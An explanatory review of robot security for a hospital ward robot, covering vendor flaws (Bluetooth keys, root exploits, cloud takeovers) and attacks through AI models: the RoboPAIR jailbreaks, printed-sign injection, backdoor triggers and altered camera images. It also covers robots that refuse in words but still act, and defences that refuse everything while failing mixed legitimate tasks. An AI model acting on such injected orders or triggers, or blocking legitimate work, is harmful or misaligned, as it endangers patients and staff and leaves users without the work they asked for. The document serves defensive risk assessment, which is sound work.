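The Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, has this problem. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, analyzed the software around it and found that one key, identical on every Go2, protected the opening Bluetooth handshake, the Wi-Fi password the owner then sends, and the data that starts the remote-control session. Because all three depend on the same key, they amount to one barrier in a security review.

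Multiplying probabilities can also overstate the risk when routes share a weakness. If six independent routes each have a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 26%. If all six depend on the same unpatched program, that chance is still 5%, and one patch closes them all. The estimates are also unreliable, because an attacker can buy the same model of robot and practise until every step works. Writing the shared weakness beside every arrow that depends on it is therefore more useful to a reviewer than calculating a percentage.

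### Describing a path in five parts

Feng and colleagues describe each attack chain by five features: entry point, propagation path, coupling interface, physical consequence, and stealth or persistence. The least familiar is the coupling interface, the point where something digital gains control over the machine. For a software update, this is where the robot accepts a downloaded file as part of its control software. A reviewer could describe one of the ward robot's routes as follows.

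| Feature | The ward robot's Bluetooth route |
|---|---|
| Entry point | The Bluetooth setup service |
| Propagation path | Main computer, then motion controller |
| Coupling interface | The message that sets the speed of the wheels |
| Physical consequence | The robot drives to the stairwell |
| Stealth or persistence | The app still shows "idle", and the attacker's program survives a restart |

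The coupling interface is worth listing separately because ordinary software checks often miss problems there. Feng and colleagues point out that an injected message can pass every format check yet be wrong for the robot's present state or arrive at the wrong time. For example, a command to move at 0.5 metres per second may be correctly formatted but dangerous when the robot is at the top of a flight of stairs.

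The survey sorts representative attacks into six chains, which begin with deceived sensors, compromised controllers, injected messages, tampered updates, false task instructions from the cloud, and leaked data. The last chain runs the other way, from the robot to the cloud. A stolen map of a home may help a burglar even though it doesn't move any motor. Feng and colleagues also note that accidents can follow the same paths as attacks, for example when a worn part or a late message corrupts the control loop. A hospital that blocks such a path near the motors may therefore get some protection against accidents too.

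The survey's scheme has weaknesses. It groups "stealth or persistence" together, but a reviewer should record them separately, since an invisible attack may vanish when the robot restarts and an obvious one may survive. The physical consequences are also defined broadly: the entry for a compromised controller is overload, deviation or damage, which could mean anything from a spoiled workpiece to a wrecked arm. The scheme also has no place to record how much of an attack chain anyone has demonstrated, which varies widely among published attacks on robots.

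Researchers may show that they can run their own programs on a robot's computer, that the robot accepts a movement command from a stranger, or that it moves, but very few measure the movement. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018), an early study, searched the public internet for robots whose ROS master answered strangers. (In the first version of ROS, the master is the program that puts a robot's parts in touch with each other.) With the owner's consent, the researchers took over one of the robots they found to show that an outsider could read its sensors and control its actuators (its motors and other moving parts). They also found two of their own robots, a drone and a Baxter research robot, which they had never meant to put online. People drawing a path graph from memory would leave out an unintended internet connection like this.

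### From Bluetooth to the main computer

The owner of a new Unitree robot uses Bluetooth to send it the name and password of a Wi-Fi network. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that the robot didn't check these for hidden commands, and that every unit used the same encryption key. Their attack, UniPwn, gives anyone within Bluetooth range root access to the G1, H1 and R1 humanoids and the four-legged Go2 and B2.

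In 2025 the two of them and Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics described the attack in a brief on the G1, *Cybersecurity AI*, which has the same main title as the later paper on three consumer robots. Alias Robotics had also audited the G1's software. The robot's main computer runs 26 background programs under one supervisor. Every five minutes, the robot sent remote servers a report on its battery, its orientation, and the torque and temperature of every joint. The auditors recorded this traffic for ten minutes, long enough for two or three reports.

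They also installed an AI hacking agent on the robot. The agent mapped the manufacturer's cloud and prepared attacks on it, but the team chose not to carry them out. The hospital's graph therefore needs arrows out of the robot as well as into it, because an attacker who reaches the robot by Bluetooth may be able to use it to attack other machines on the ward network.

The brief does not report any test that made the G1 move. The status reports include whether the motion software is switched on, so somebody with root access could probably interfere with movement, but a reviewer should record that step as inferred. The brief is also unreliable on one precondition, because its table comparing the G1 with the industry average lists the robot as having no hardcoded secrets, which contradicts the finding about the shared key. Bluetooth remained a way in after UniPwn. The Hacker News reported that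 Laflamme's 2026 attack on the G1 EDU, which he calls UniBLEed, can also begin there.

### Ten flaws in a robot dog

Huang and colleagues reported ten flaws in the Go2 in December 2025. Five concern wireless setup and network access, four concern the app, the cloud and the robot's conversational AI, and one concerns a hardware port. Someone with a USB cable could use the port to copy or replace all of the robot's software. One of the ten is a different kind of path because it involves persuading the AI model to ignore its restrictions.

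The flaw closest to the motors is in the phone app. The app runs a relay that passes movement commands to the robot, and any other app on the same phone can use it without permission. The robot accepts these commands without checking who wrote them. On the ward, a nurse's phone would need its own node because a free game on that phone could become an entry point.

The cloud also treats the first account to claim a robot as its owner, and an attacker can make that claim with the serial number and the shared key. The attacker could therefore claim a new or recently reset robot before the buyer finishes setting it up. Another flaw lets an attacker cancel the real owner's claim, which leaves the robot open to be claimed again. Ownership checks like the one in the ward example therefore protect a robot only if the vendor can reliably establish who owns it.

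Huang and colleagues write that each of the ten weaknesses could independently endanger people, the robot or its surroundings. The path graph doesn't support this for all of them. An attacker with a leaked Wi-Fi password can join the network, but still needs another step in the graph to move the robot, such as using the factory password that the team found on the Go2's remote login. The way several of the flaws fit together is better evidence of danger. The team lists motion tests with malformed commands among its methods but reports no measured movement. Its findings support the claim that outsiders can forge movement commands, but not any claim about how fast or far a hijacked Go2 would go.

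### Closing one way in and leaving another

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two further attacks on the Go2 that Laflamme found with a fellow researcher, Ruikai. Two days after receiving the robot on 24 October 2025, they found that its middleware accepted a program from an unauthenticated sender on the network and ran it with root access.

Unitree asked the two researchers to try newer firmware. The attack failed on that version because it hid the message channels the attack relied on. But the component that ran the programs was still vulnerable, and on the same day they found another way to reach it, by altering the ready-made actions stored in the phone app. When a vendor reports a fix, the reviewer should ask whether it repaired the vulnerable component or only removed one path to it.

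In both demonstrations, the attacker's program ran when someone pressed a particular combination of buttons on the robot's handheld controller. This arrangement also made the access persistent. The need for a button press offers little reassurance, because an operator who knows nothing of the attack could press the combination.

Unitree released firmware 1.1.13 in February 2026 to close the route through the app. Laflamme expects the middleware route to stay open in the EDU edition of the Go2 because of that edition's purpose. If the hospital had that edition, it would have to block the route somewhere else, for example by putting the robot on a network that no other device can join.

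### A factory arm on a flat network

In May 2026, Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) disclosed a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs the company's collaborative arms. A network interface called the Dashboard Server passed text it received to the operating system without sanitizing it. Anyone who could reach the interface could run commands on the arm's controller without a password. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and version 5.25.1 fixes it.

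Universal Robots says an attacker can exploit the flaw only if the interface is switched on and reachable over a network. It says its robots aren't designed for direct access from the internet, which a company firewall typically prevents. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, Vera Mens of Claroty, who found the flaw, agrees that these networks are generally not public. But she says they are often flat, meaning they have no internal barriers, so an attacker who gets into any machine on one may be able to reach the robots. A firewall may therefore block the path from the internet to the factory network but not the path from an office computer to the robot arm.

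Owners who can't update straight away can switch the interface off or limit it to trusted machines. Either measure would be enough for this flaw, because both remove the same link in the attack path.

Mens warns that an attacker could take over one arm, possibly endangering people, or a whole fleet and its attached equipment. She doesn't describe a test in which an arm moved, and the manufacturer's advisory doesn't discuss movement. The US cybersecurity agency's notice, *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (CISA, 2026), reports no known public exploitation. Universal Robots has confirmed that an attacker can run code on the arm's controller. That is a good reason to update, but it doesn't show whether the same attacker could change the safety limits, as IOActive's researcher did on the company's simulator in 2017.

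### A robot that takes orders from strangers

An attacker can sometimes control a robot's movement without root access. On the Vision 60, strangers could steer the robot and use its emergency stop through a web page with no login, according to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026). This path has only one step between the robot's internal Wi-Fi and its movement controls. A modified copy of the operator's app could also join a session already under way without disconnecting or alerting the real operator.

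An earlier advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), covers robot software version 0.27.2. An attacker could imitate the operator's tablet and send any valid command over Wi-Fi or a mobile phone network, because the robot didn't encrypt the traffic or check who sent it. Someone with physical access could join the robot's internal network by plugging a Wi-Fi access point into one of its sockets. The researchers also recovered the Wi-Fi password, which the app stored in encrypted form.

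The 2025 and 2026 advisories concern different versions, and neither shows that any robot had both flaws at once. A reviewer can still draw a path from the recovered password in the first to the open web page in the second as something to check, with "both flaws present on this robot" as its precondition.

INCIBE knew of no fix in either case. Its descriptions are the most direct in these recent cases because it states outright that an outsider could control the robot's movements. However, neither advisory includes a test record, so a site manager can't learn from them how fast the robot went or whether its obstacle avoidance stayed on. The emergency stop also matters, because an attacker who can only stop the robot can still stop it in a fire door.

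### From a cloud account to somebody else's floor

A researcher known as tokay0 used one Shark vacuum's certificate to command another. On models with the right hardware, he could also get the live camera picture, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that he gained remote control of the second vacuum but does not describe how it moved, so the link between remote control and the wheels remains unclear.

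He also monitored a single region of the cloud for a day, and over 1.5 million serial numbers from Shark devices appeared there. Roughly 674,000 of those devices gave the kind of reply associated with the command feature, which suggests that one cloud mistake might have exposed up to that many vacuums in the region. He did not take over those machines, and no public evidence shows that criminals did.

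Azdoufal gained similar access in a different way, while experimenting with his DJI vacuum. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that he could reach 6,700 machines and attributes this to poor access controls on DJI's servers. Both faults were in a cloud service, so one missing check gave access to every affected machine.

The Shark case also shows why the phrase "needs physical access" can mislead. The attacker had to open up a vacuum, but it could be one bought from a shop, and nobody had to go near the vacuum that carried out the commands. A reviewer should therefore write down whose machine the attacker has to touch.

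### What a new database counts

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a public database of disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The security company VicOne helped build it. In CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity*, the group presents robots as the next target for hackers after browsers and cars. Modern Robotics & A.I. published the following figures from its first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

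| What the group counted | Records | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can use it over a network or from nearby | 897 (79.1%) | 1,134 assessed |
| An attacker has to touch the hardware | 8 | 1,134 assessed |
| It works over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 (65.5%) | 255 specific to robots |
| The group confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 (49.8%) | 255 specific to robots |
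| The group judged that it could have serious physical safety effects | 81 (31.8%) | 255 specific to robots |

The percentages have different denominators. The 1,134 assessed records include AI software, so the 79.1% doesn't describe robots alone, although Modern Robotics & A.I. presents it under a heading about robot flaws. The small number of hardware attacks may also partly reflect what researchers choose to test, since testing an app or a network service is cheaper than taking a robot apart.

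Only 127 of the 255 robot records have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the other 128 flaws may also have been fixed, for example if a vendor repaired its cloud quietly or released an update that no outsider has tested. Since 167 of the 255 flaws can be exploited without a login and 128 have no confirmed fix, at least 40 must fall into both groups.

A similar calculation is much less informative about physical danger. Of the 255 records, 81 have possible serious effects and 167 need no login. Those two counts add up to only 248, so they need not overlap, and anywhere from none to all of the 81 could be open to an attacker without a login. A buyer would have to read the individual records to find out. The group also stresses that the 81 rest on its own analysis, not on proven attacks.

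## Paths that run through the AI model

Suppose the hospital blocks all six routes to the ward robot's motion controller. The visitor in the scope record, who has no password or tools, walks in with a sheet of paper with an instruction for robots to go to the stairwell. The camera photographs the paper, and the planner reads it correctly. If the planner treats the words as an order, it sends a command to the motion controller, as it normally does, and the robot sets off for the stairs. A network scan would find nothing wrong, because every computer is working as designed.

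*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 58 attacks and 61 defences, traces this problem to the inputs such robots use. A conventional robot works from structured goals and sensor readings, but one with a large AI model may also use free-form speech, text in the scene, stored memories and messages from other robots. Anything that influences the robot's decisions has some influence over its motors.

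The access an attacker needs varies widely. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs.

### Spoken and typed instructions

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues built RoboPAIR, which automatically searches for jailbreaks that work on a robot's model (*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, 2024). They tested it on three systems, with seven harmful tasks per system and five trials per task.

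| System | What counted as success | Plain request | Fixed template | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Dolphins, a driving model | A written plan for a filmed scene | 5 of 35 | 33 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | The robot executed actions that served the task | 1 of 35 | 30 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2, with a GPT-3.5 voice mode | The robot physically did what the attacker asked | 3 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

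The template column matters most to a hospital. A template written once, without any search, worked nearly as well as RoboPAIR, so the attacker needed little skill.

The tasks sound more dangerous than the robot's movements were. To "deliver a bomb", the Go2 walked forward one metre and sat down, which is harmless unless it is carrying a bomb. The researchers could also prompt the Go2 to switch off its obstacle avoidance, after which it would walk into whatever was in front of it. This result is more worrying, but the paper gives it less space.

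They prepared the wording of the orders on OpenAI's service, then read them aloud into the Go2's phone app. To do the same on the ward, an attacker would need a nurse's phone or a robot that accepts voice commands from anyone in the room.

*BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had studied voice attacks a few months earlier, using 277 harmful requests that ranged from physical harm to fraud. In 2025, researchers at GEEKCon, a security conference, went further and took over robots by talking to them, according to Villpress' *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*. The attack could also spread to other robots, even offline ones, because wireless signals could still reach them. A conference demonstration shows that a takeover can work, but not how often. Even so, in a hospital with several robots, the one with the least protected microphone may be a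 way into the others.

An attacker can also exploit a model's caution. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) inserted very short phrases that sounded like safety warnings into a robot's audio, which could make the model halt or abandon its task. This attack relies on safety training, so making the model more cautious could make the attack easier.

These early results come from older models, but the path still exists. In October 2026, *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* reported that a planner without added defences failed on nearly every instruction in two sets of hazardous requests.

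### Signs and images in the scene

A model that can read road signs can also read one printed by an attacker. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* with a small robotic car blocked by another vehicle, so the right decision was to stop. They put printed signs on or beside the obstacle, varied the lighting and positions, and recorded how often each of two models produced a command to keep going.

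| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

The attacker in this test never touches the car or its network, but the team assumed that the attacker knew the car's task and the model's standing instructions and could test signs on the same model beforehand. The percentages are based on the model's answers to photographs from the car's camera, so they measure bad decisions rather than collisions.

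The team tested a complete sequence of movements with a simulated drone that had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. The drone landed on the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign on it.

In a related test on still images, GPT-4o picked the wrong roof 73% of the time when both the words and the colours of the sign were optimised. Good words in plain colours worked about 26% of the time, and poor words in optimised colours worked only 6% of the time. A visitor who wrote a sign with a marker pen would therefore probably succeed less often. To reach the higher rate, an attacker needs to test signs on the model beforehand, which anyone can do if the model is on public sale. A reviewer should find out which model the robot uses and whether outsiders can query it.

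Better models may not solve this. Signs designed on one set of images worked on new images more reliably with GPT-4o than with InternVL, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's better ability to read text. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked, so staff might walk past one without understanding it. The hospital could hide all text from the model, but the robot would then miss a "wet floor" sign too.

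Cues in a scene other than printed words can also mislead a robot. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a test called Shawshank that gives the robot no openly harmful instruction and relies on its surroundings to mislead it. Shawshank's success rate was 2.5 times that of BadRobot.

Subtly altered images can also make VLAs stop acting and ignore their instructions. *FreezeVLA* (2025) demonstrated this with three models on four sets of simulated tasks, but did not test a real robot. The same altered image could work against many different instructions. The attack is white-box, meaning it requires access to the model's internals. That rules out most visitors if the vendor keeps its model private, but some VLAs are free to download.

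### Triggers planted in training

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, such as a rare word or a particular object, and then does what the attacker chose.

*TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting triggers while a robot is running, compares three of these attacks on a simulated arm that is supposed to put two groceries in a basket. With BadVLA, a white patch in view makes the arm move away from the groceries. With DropVLA, the gripper opens partway through the task. With GoBA, the arm picks up and carries a "toxic box" instead. A supervisor might notice an arm that wanders off, but GoBA's movements look competent throughout, and only the choice of object is wrong. GoBA's triggers are ordinary physical objects, so somebody who knows nothing about the attack could set it off by putting one on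 the table.

*AttackVLA* (2025) includes tests on a real seven-jointed Franka arm. In one example, a certain word in the instruction, combined with a purple ball in view, makes the robot carry out a sequence of movements that the attacker picked in advance.

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2026, attacks the planner instead. Many robots share one large language model on a central server, and each adds a soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers that adapts the model to its job. The researchers left the shared model unchanged and planted their triggers in the soft prompt. An attacker would have to supply the data used to train the soft prompt or get into the tuning process. A contractor hired to adapt the planner to a hospital ward would have that access.

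Across seven language models, a trigger word produced the malicious plan in 97% to 100% of tests. Without a trigger, the planners behaved safely at least 99% of the time. Their average success on six simulated household tasks was about the same as before the attack, so a buyer's acceptance test would probably not reveal the attack. But the averages hide large changes on individual tasks. With Llama 2, success at reading a book fell from 91% to 70%, while success at watching television rose from 5% to 51%. The test is too noisy to show that the attack left ordinary performance unchanged.

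Crude backdoors are easier to find and more likely to hurt someone by accident. When the team planted ten triggers chosen in the conventional way, unrelated words set off the attack up to 72% of the time. The team's own method of choosing triggers reduced this to 2.5%.

For the hardware demonstration, the team mounted a UR5e arm on a wheeled base and gave it a toy knife, toy fruit and a toy hand. When someone asked it to serve an apple and included the trigger word, the planner wrote six steps, ending with cutting the hand, and the arm carried them out. The team gives no count of trials for the real arm, so the 97% to 100% figure applies only to written plans. DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, makes clear that the hand was a model, but the headline greatly overstates what a test with a toy knife can show. The arm could carry out the plan only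 because the software below the planner accepted a hand as something to cut, and a check in that software could have stopped it.

The same university's companion work, *PROTEA* (2026), proposes a defence against malicious plans and notes that earlier defences often missed attacks or raised false alarms.

### Altered camera images

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, left the instructions and the training data alone and changed the camera images on which the robot bases its movements. They describe the attacker's problem as finding the smallest change θ to the sensor input X for which

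Φ(f(X + θ)) ∉ S_safe.

Here f is the robot's policy, Φ gives the state of the robot and its surroundings after the action, and S_safe is the set of safe states. The attack succeeds only if the outcome is unsafe, which is a stricter test than many studies use. An arm that stalls or misses the cup has failed at its task but may not have endangered anyone.

The researchers drew on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, to define "unsafe". A violation is critical if a robot with a hazardous tool gets too close to a person. The two less severe classes, dangerous and risky, cover excessive speed and contact with forbidden objects. In a benchmark of nine scenarios with two models, ACT and Baku, the attack succeeded on average in 52% of critical cases, 67% of dangerous cases and 50% of risky cases. The researchers also report experiments on a physical robot.

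An attacker who changes images between the camera and the model has usually broken into part of the system already, so this path tends to begin with an ordinary software flaw. Sending speed commands would be simpler, but the vendor may have protected those and left the camera feed open. Altering images is also harder to spot, because the robot's own policy issues every command and, in these tests, the movements stayed smooth.

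### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A chatbot that refuses a harmful request normally produces nothing harmful, because its only output is text. A robot's model may produce both a reply to the user and a command for the machine, and the two can conflict. Zhang and colleagues use the term "safety misalignment" for one form of this conflict, in which the robot declines the request aloud but still outputs the harmful action. A VLA that outputs only movements cannot refuse in words.

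Zhang and colleagues point out that many jailbreaks get a model to write something alarming without making any robot move. PAIR, an older attack designed for chatbots, succeeded in only 5 of 35 trials on the Jackal, because its results used the robot's commands incorrectly.

Suppose a tester makes 100 harmful requests to the ward robot, and it refuses 90 of them in words. In 15 of those 90 cases the arm moves anyway, and 4 of the 10 requests it accepts produce commands that the robot can't run. Judging by the transcript alone, the tester would report a 10% failure rate, but the robot does something harmful 21 times.

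Reading the model's reasoning doesn't fix this, because the reasoning can include signs that the model understood the danger even when its command is unsafe. In one of the tests with the robotic car, GPT-4o's reasoning included the risk of a collision if the car moved forward, but the model still output a command to proceed, citing the printed sign.

Getting a robot to say something unsafe is equally weak evidence that it can be made to move unsafely. Huang and colleagues, who found ten flaws in the Go2, got insults and unsafe role-play from the robot in Chinese after it had refused the same requests in English. They warn that the weakness could extend to movement, but demonstrated it only in conversation.

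Models also do not learn to refuse many dangerous instructions. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, George Pappas, one of RoboPAIR's developers, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine over a mug but dangerous over somebody's hand. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* that a refusal in text is not enough unless the movement that follows is also safe.

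A robot that refuses everything can even score well when a test counts refusals. In the October 2026 tests of planners, all four defences scored above 80% on requests with no legitimate content, where refusing everything was the right answer. On requests that mixed a proper task with a harmful one, three of them scored only 16% to 20%. The fourth, RuleGraph, stopped every attack and scored about 84%.

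### Adding the model to the path graph

The reviewer can add the model to the ward robot's graph just as they would a computer, with an arrow for everything that can influence it.

| From | To | Precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Any voice in the room | Planner | The robot takes spoken orders from people other than the nurses |
| Text in the camera's view | Planner | The planner treats words in the scene as orders |
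| Training data | Planner or policy | A supplier can alter the examples, and the trigger turns up on the ward |
| Altered camera images | Policy | The attacker already controls the camera link or the main computer |
| Planner | Policy, then motion controller | None, because the robot needs this link to work |

The repairs that cut all six network routes leave the first two arrows in place, and a visitor can use both. The training-data arrow requires two conditions, so it becomes an AND branch in an attack tree. The hospital can weaken that arrow by asking who trained and adapted the model, and on whose data.

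It also helps to record where the attacker first gains influence, which is how Liu, Guo and colleagues classify attacks. If the camera correctly reads a hostile sign, the weakness is that the planner treats text in the scene as an order. If someone has altered the image itself, the weakness is in the sensor or its connection. The robot may make the same wrong turn in both cases, but encrypting the camera link would fix only the second.

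An attack step that relies on a learned model may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so its precondition needs a success rate. A useful entry also includes the model version, the attacker's access, the test conditions, and whether a successful attack changed the robot's words, its plan or its movement. For example, the conditions and result might be recorded as "printed sign at 2 metres, daylight: turned towards the stairwell in 3 of 50 runs, and in 0 of 50 without the sign".

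The rate without an attack belongs there because some of the danger may not come from attackers. InternVL's output directed the car to drive at the obstacle 17% of the time with no sign present, and a robot that does this needs attention even if nobody attacks it.

Three runs in 50 is 6%, which sounds low. But if the robot passes the sign 40 times a day, and each pass is independent, the chance of at least one wrong turn that day is

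1 − 0.94⁴⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The passes are unlikely to be fully independent. Liu, Chen and colleagues note that success depends on the robot's pose, the lighting and the layout of objects, so a sign in a poor spot might fail all day, while one in a good spot might work almost every time. The calculation still shows why an attack with a low success rate per attempt shouldn't be rated "low" for feasibility when the attacker can keep trying. If staff would notice the first failure and remove the sign, the rate for a single attempt is a better guide to feasibility.

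A clean test record is also weaker evidence than it seems. A robot that fails 8% of the time would complete 35 independent trials without a failure about once in 20. Finding no successful attacks in 35 trials is therefore a reason to run more trials before closing the path.

### Which weaknesses to fix first

Huang and colleagues argue that discussion of robot security focuses far too much on the model. In their study of the Go2, nine of the ten flaws were outside the model, and they conclude that the main risks come from the surrounding system. They add that even a perfectly aligned model can't make up for weak authentication or an open hardware port.

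The argument about authentication is hard to dispute, but the count is weaker evidence. It covers one robot, and the team examined the Bluetooth, network, app, cloud and hardware in detail but tested the model with a set of multilingual prompts. Researchers who spent most of their time on the model might well have found a different ratio.

The claim about where research attention goes has better support. Liu, Guo and colleagues found that research on attacks concentrates on perception and the commands a model issues, with little on middleware and networks. But they set out to study robots with large AI models, and only 5 of their 58 attack records come from work centred on the surrounding infrastructure. A collection chosen that way would show a gap in middleware research even if other security researchers had studied middleware thoroughly. Liu, Guo and colleagues also caution that the number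 of papers on a weakness doesn't measure how dangerous it is.

The opposing argument is that a fully patched robot can still follow the wrong person's orders. Burbano and colleagues needed no software flaw for their attack, and the Go2 in the RoboPAIR tests received its commands through its normal app. These experiments are good evidence that patching isn't enough, but much weaker evidence about injuries, because many measured written plans, answers to photographs or simulated movements, and the physical demonstrations used harmless props or actions.

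*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rejects the choice between the two. It attributes many failures to mismatches between a robot's layers and makes four claims.

- **A sensible plan can be physically unsafe.** Language leaves out force, friction and timing. The arm that wiped a bare memory module with a wet tissue was following a perfectly reasonable instruction.
- **The same action can have different results.** A small change in the robot's posture or in what it is touching can make a safe command dangerous, so approving a command once doesn't make it safe everywhere.
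- **Small errors can grow.** A slight mistake in perception affects the plan, which affects the movement and the next camera image.
- **Safe steps can add up to an unsafe result.** A robot may leave a linen cart on one side of a fire door and later a chair on the other. Each is allowed, but together they block the exit.

Ma and colleagues reviewed existing work, so their evidence is only as good as the studies they collected. The first two claims are well supported, and the physics of a moving robot also gives reason to expect the second. The third is true of some systems but not others, because engineers use feedback to correct small errors before they grow. The fourth is a good reason to test whole tasks as well as single commands.

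Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, object that Ma and colleagues don't work out which attacks and defences belong to each component. This is a real shortcoming for a hospital, which can't tell from "a mismatch between layers" what to repair. The two Chinese teams are less opposed than their papers' titles suggest, since four of the people who studied the Go2 also co-wrote the survey.

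The hospital should usually fix the software flaws first. An intruder with root access can alter the camera images, replace the model or bypass it, so a factory password left on the main computer also opens most of the attack paths that run through the model. Changing that password is easy, and anyone can check that it worked. Nobody can yet patch a planner so that it never acts on the wrong sign, so for now the hospital has to assume that the model will sometimes issue a harmful command, and check what would keep that command from harming a patient.

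## Safety limits between a hostile command and a person

An attacker who can send commands to the ward robot's motion controller may not be able to hurt anyone. The motor drives may not supply enough current for a hard blow, the laser scanner may stop the robot two metres from a bed, or a nurse may press the emergency stop button. These mechanisms are called safety functions because they are meant to prevent injury whatever the main software does. For each reachable path, where the attacker described in the scope record can carry out every step, the reviewer lists the limits that could prevent injury and works out which would still hold after the compromise.

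### From the motor outwards

The entries below are for the imaginary ward robot, and a real robot may differ in any of them.

| Limit | Where it runs | Who can change its settings | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and torque limit | Each motor drive | The vendor's service tool, and perhaps the motion controller | People, and what the arm is holding |
| Speed and force limit | Safety controller | The installer, with a password | Whether the gripper holds linen or scissors |
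| Emergency stop | A button on the motor power circuit | Someone who opens the casing | Danger of any kind, since a person has to press it |
| Protective stop | Laser scanner and safety controller | The installer, who draws the zones | An arm or head above the scanner's beam |
| Check on proposed actions | Main computer | Anyone with root access there | Commands that enter below it |
| Human supervisor | Nurses' station | The ward manager | Anything the screen leaves out |

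An electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, so a cap on current also limits how hard a joint can push. But the cap has to be high enough for the arm to lift a full water jug, which means the arm can push a patient just as hard.

Emergency stops that look alike may work differently. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a remote-controlled robot with two of them. One uses software to make the arms hold their position, and the other cuts battery power to the whole robot, including its control computer. A reviewer should list them separately, because an attacker who controls the software may be able to disable only the software stop.

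Software that checks each proposed movement, known as a safety filter, usually changes the model's command as little as possible. One common type uses a number φ, which is the minimum distance the robot must keep from a person minus its actual distance. A negative φ means there is room to spare. The filter picks the command closest to the model's that satisfies

dφ/dt ≤ −λφ,

where λ is a positive setting. With λ at 1 per second, an arm half a metre outside the minimum distance can approach at up to 0.5 metres per second, and an arm 10 centimetres outside it at only 0.1. If somebody raises λ to 10, the arm can still approach at 1 metre per second from 10 centimetres outside, although the filter is running and reports no error. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, found that such a filter's guarantee against collisions holds only if its settings suit the task and the site,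 and confirmed this with collisions on a real Unitree G1.

A human supervisor can notice things that no rule covers, such as a patient reaching for the robot's arm, but needs time to take over. Gao and colleagues point out in *Physical AI* that if the handover takes longer than the remaining safety margin, the robot must be able to wait safely on its own.

### Five questions about independence

The reviewer asks whether each limit shares a computer, a network, login credentials, a sensor or an update channel with anything the attacker already controls. If it does, the reviewer can't rely on that limit without further evidence, though it may still hold.

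Putting a robot's safety electronics on a separate board helps protect people, but only if the main computer can't change the board's settings. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a teardown of an older controller for the UR3, a small arm from Universal Robots. The controller had its safety electronics on a separate board inside the same box. Yet *Industrial robot ransomware* (2019) reports that researchers with root access to a UR3's control computer disabled its default safety configuration.

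Transport robots from Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) had a similar problem. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) describes one that can carry up to 250 kg. Its laser scanners report to a safety PLC (programmable logic controller, a small computer that runs factory machines), which cuts power to the motors when something is too close. According to MiR's *PSA-007*, robots shipped before June 2020 had a default password on this PLC. Anyone on the robot's internal network could use the password to disable the emergency stop, and another flaw could let outsiders into that network through the robot's own Wi-Fi.

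The PLC was a separate computer, but it shared a network with the rest of the robot, and its password was easy to find. NVD's *CVE-2020-10276*, the US government's record of the flaw, warns that navigation keeps working after the attack, which makes the disabled safety stop hard to notice before an accident. A supervisor who saw the robot steer around people could wrongly conclude that its safety system was working. MiR now gives each robot a unique password, and owners of older robots have to change theirs. This fixes the password problem, but the reviewer still has to check who can reach the PLC over the network.

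Industrial networks often offer little protection of their own. *Towards Comprehensively Understanding the Run-time Security of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2022) tested 18 protocols that PLCs use to communicate with engineers' workstations. Sixteen had no integrity check to stop someone on the network from altering values sent to the controller or readings sent back. The tests covered ordinary control traffic, so they don't show that safety-rated links are equally weak.

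Shared sensors can also defeat independence. If navigation and the protective stop use the same laser scanner, somebody who covers it with tape may blind both. A shared update channel is easier to overlook because nobody on the ward sees it. If the vendor's server can replace both the planner and the safety controller's software, one stolen vendor password may let an attacker change both. Gao and colleagues also list shared power, memory and processor time, since an overloaded computer may return a filter's result after the arm has moved.

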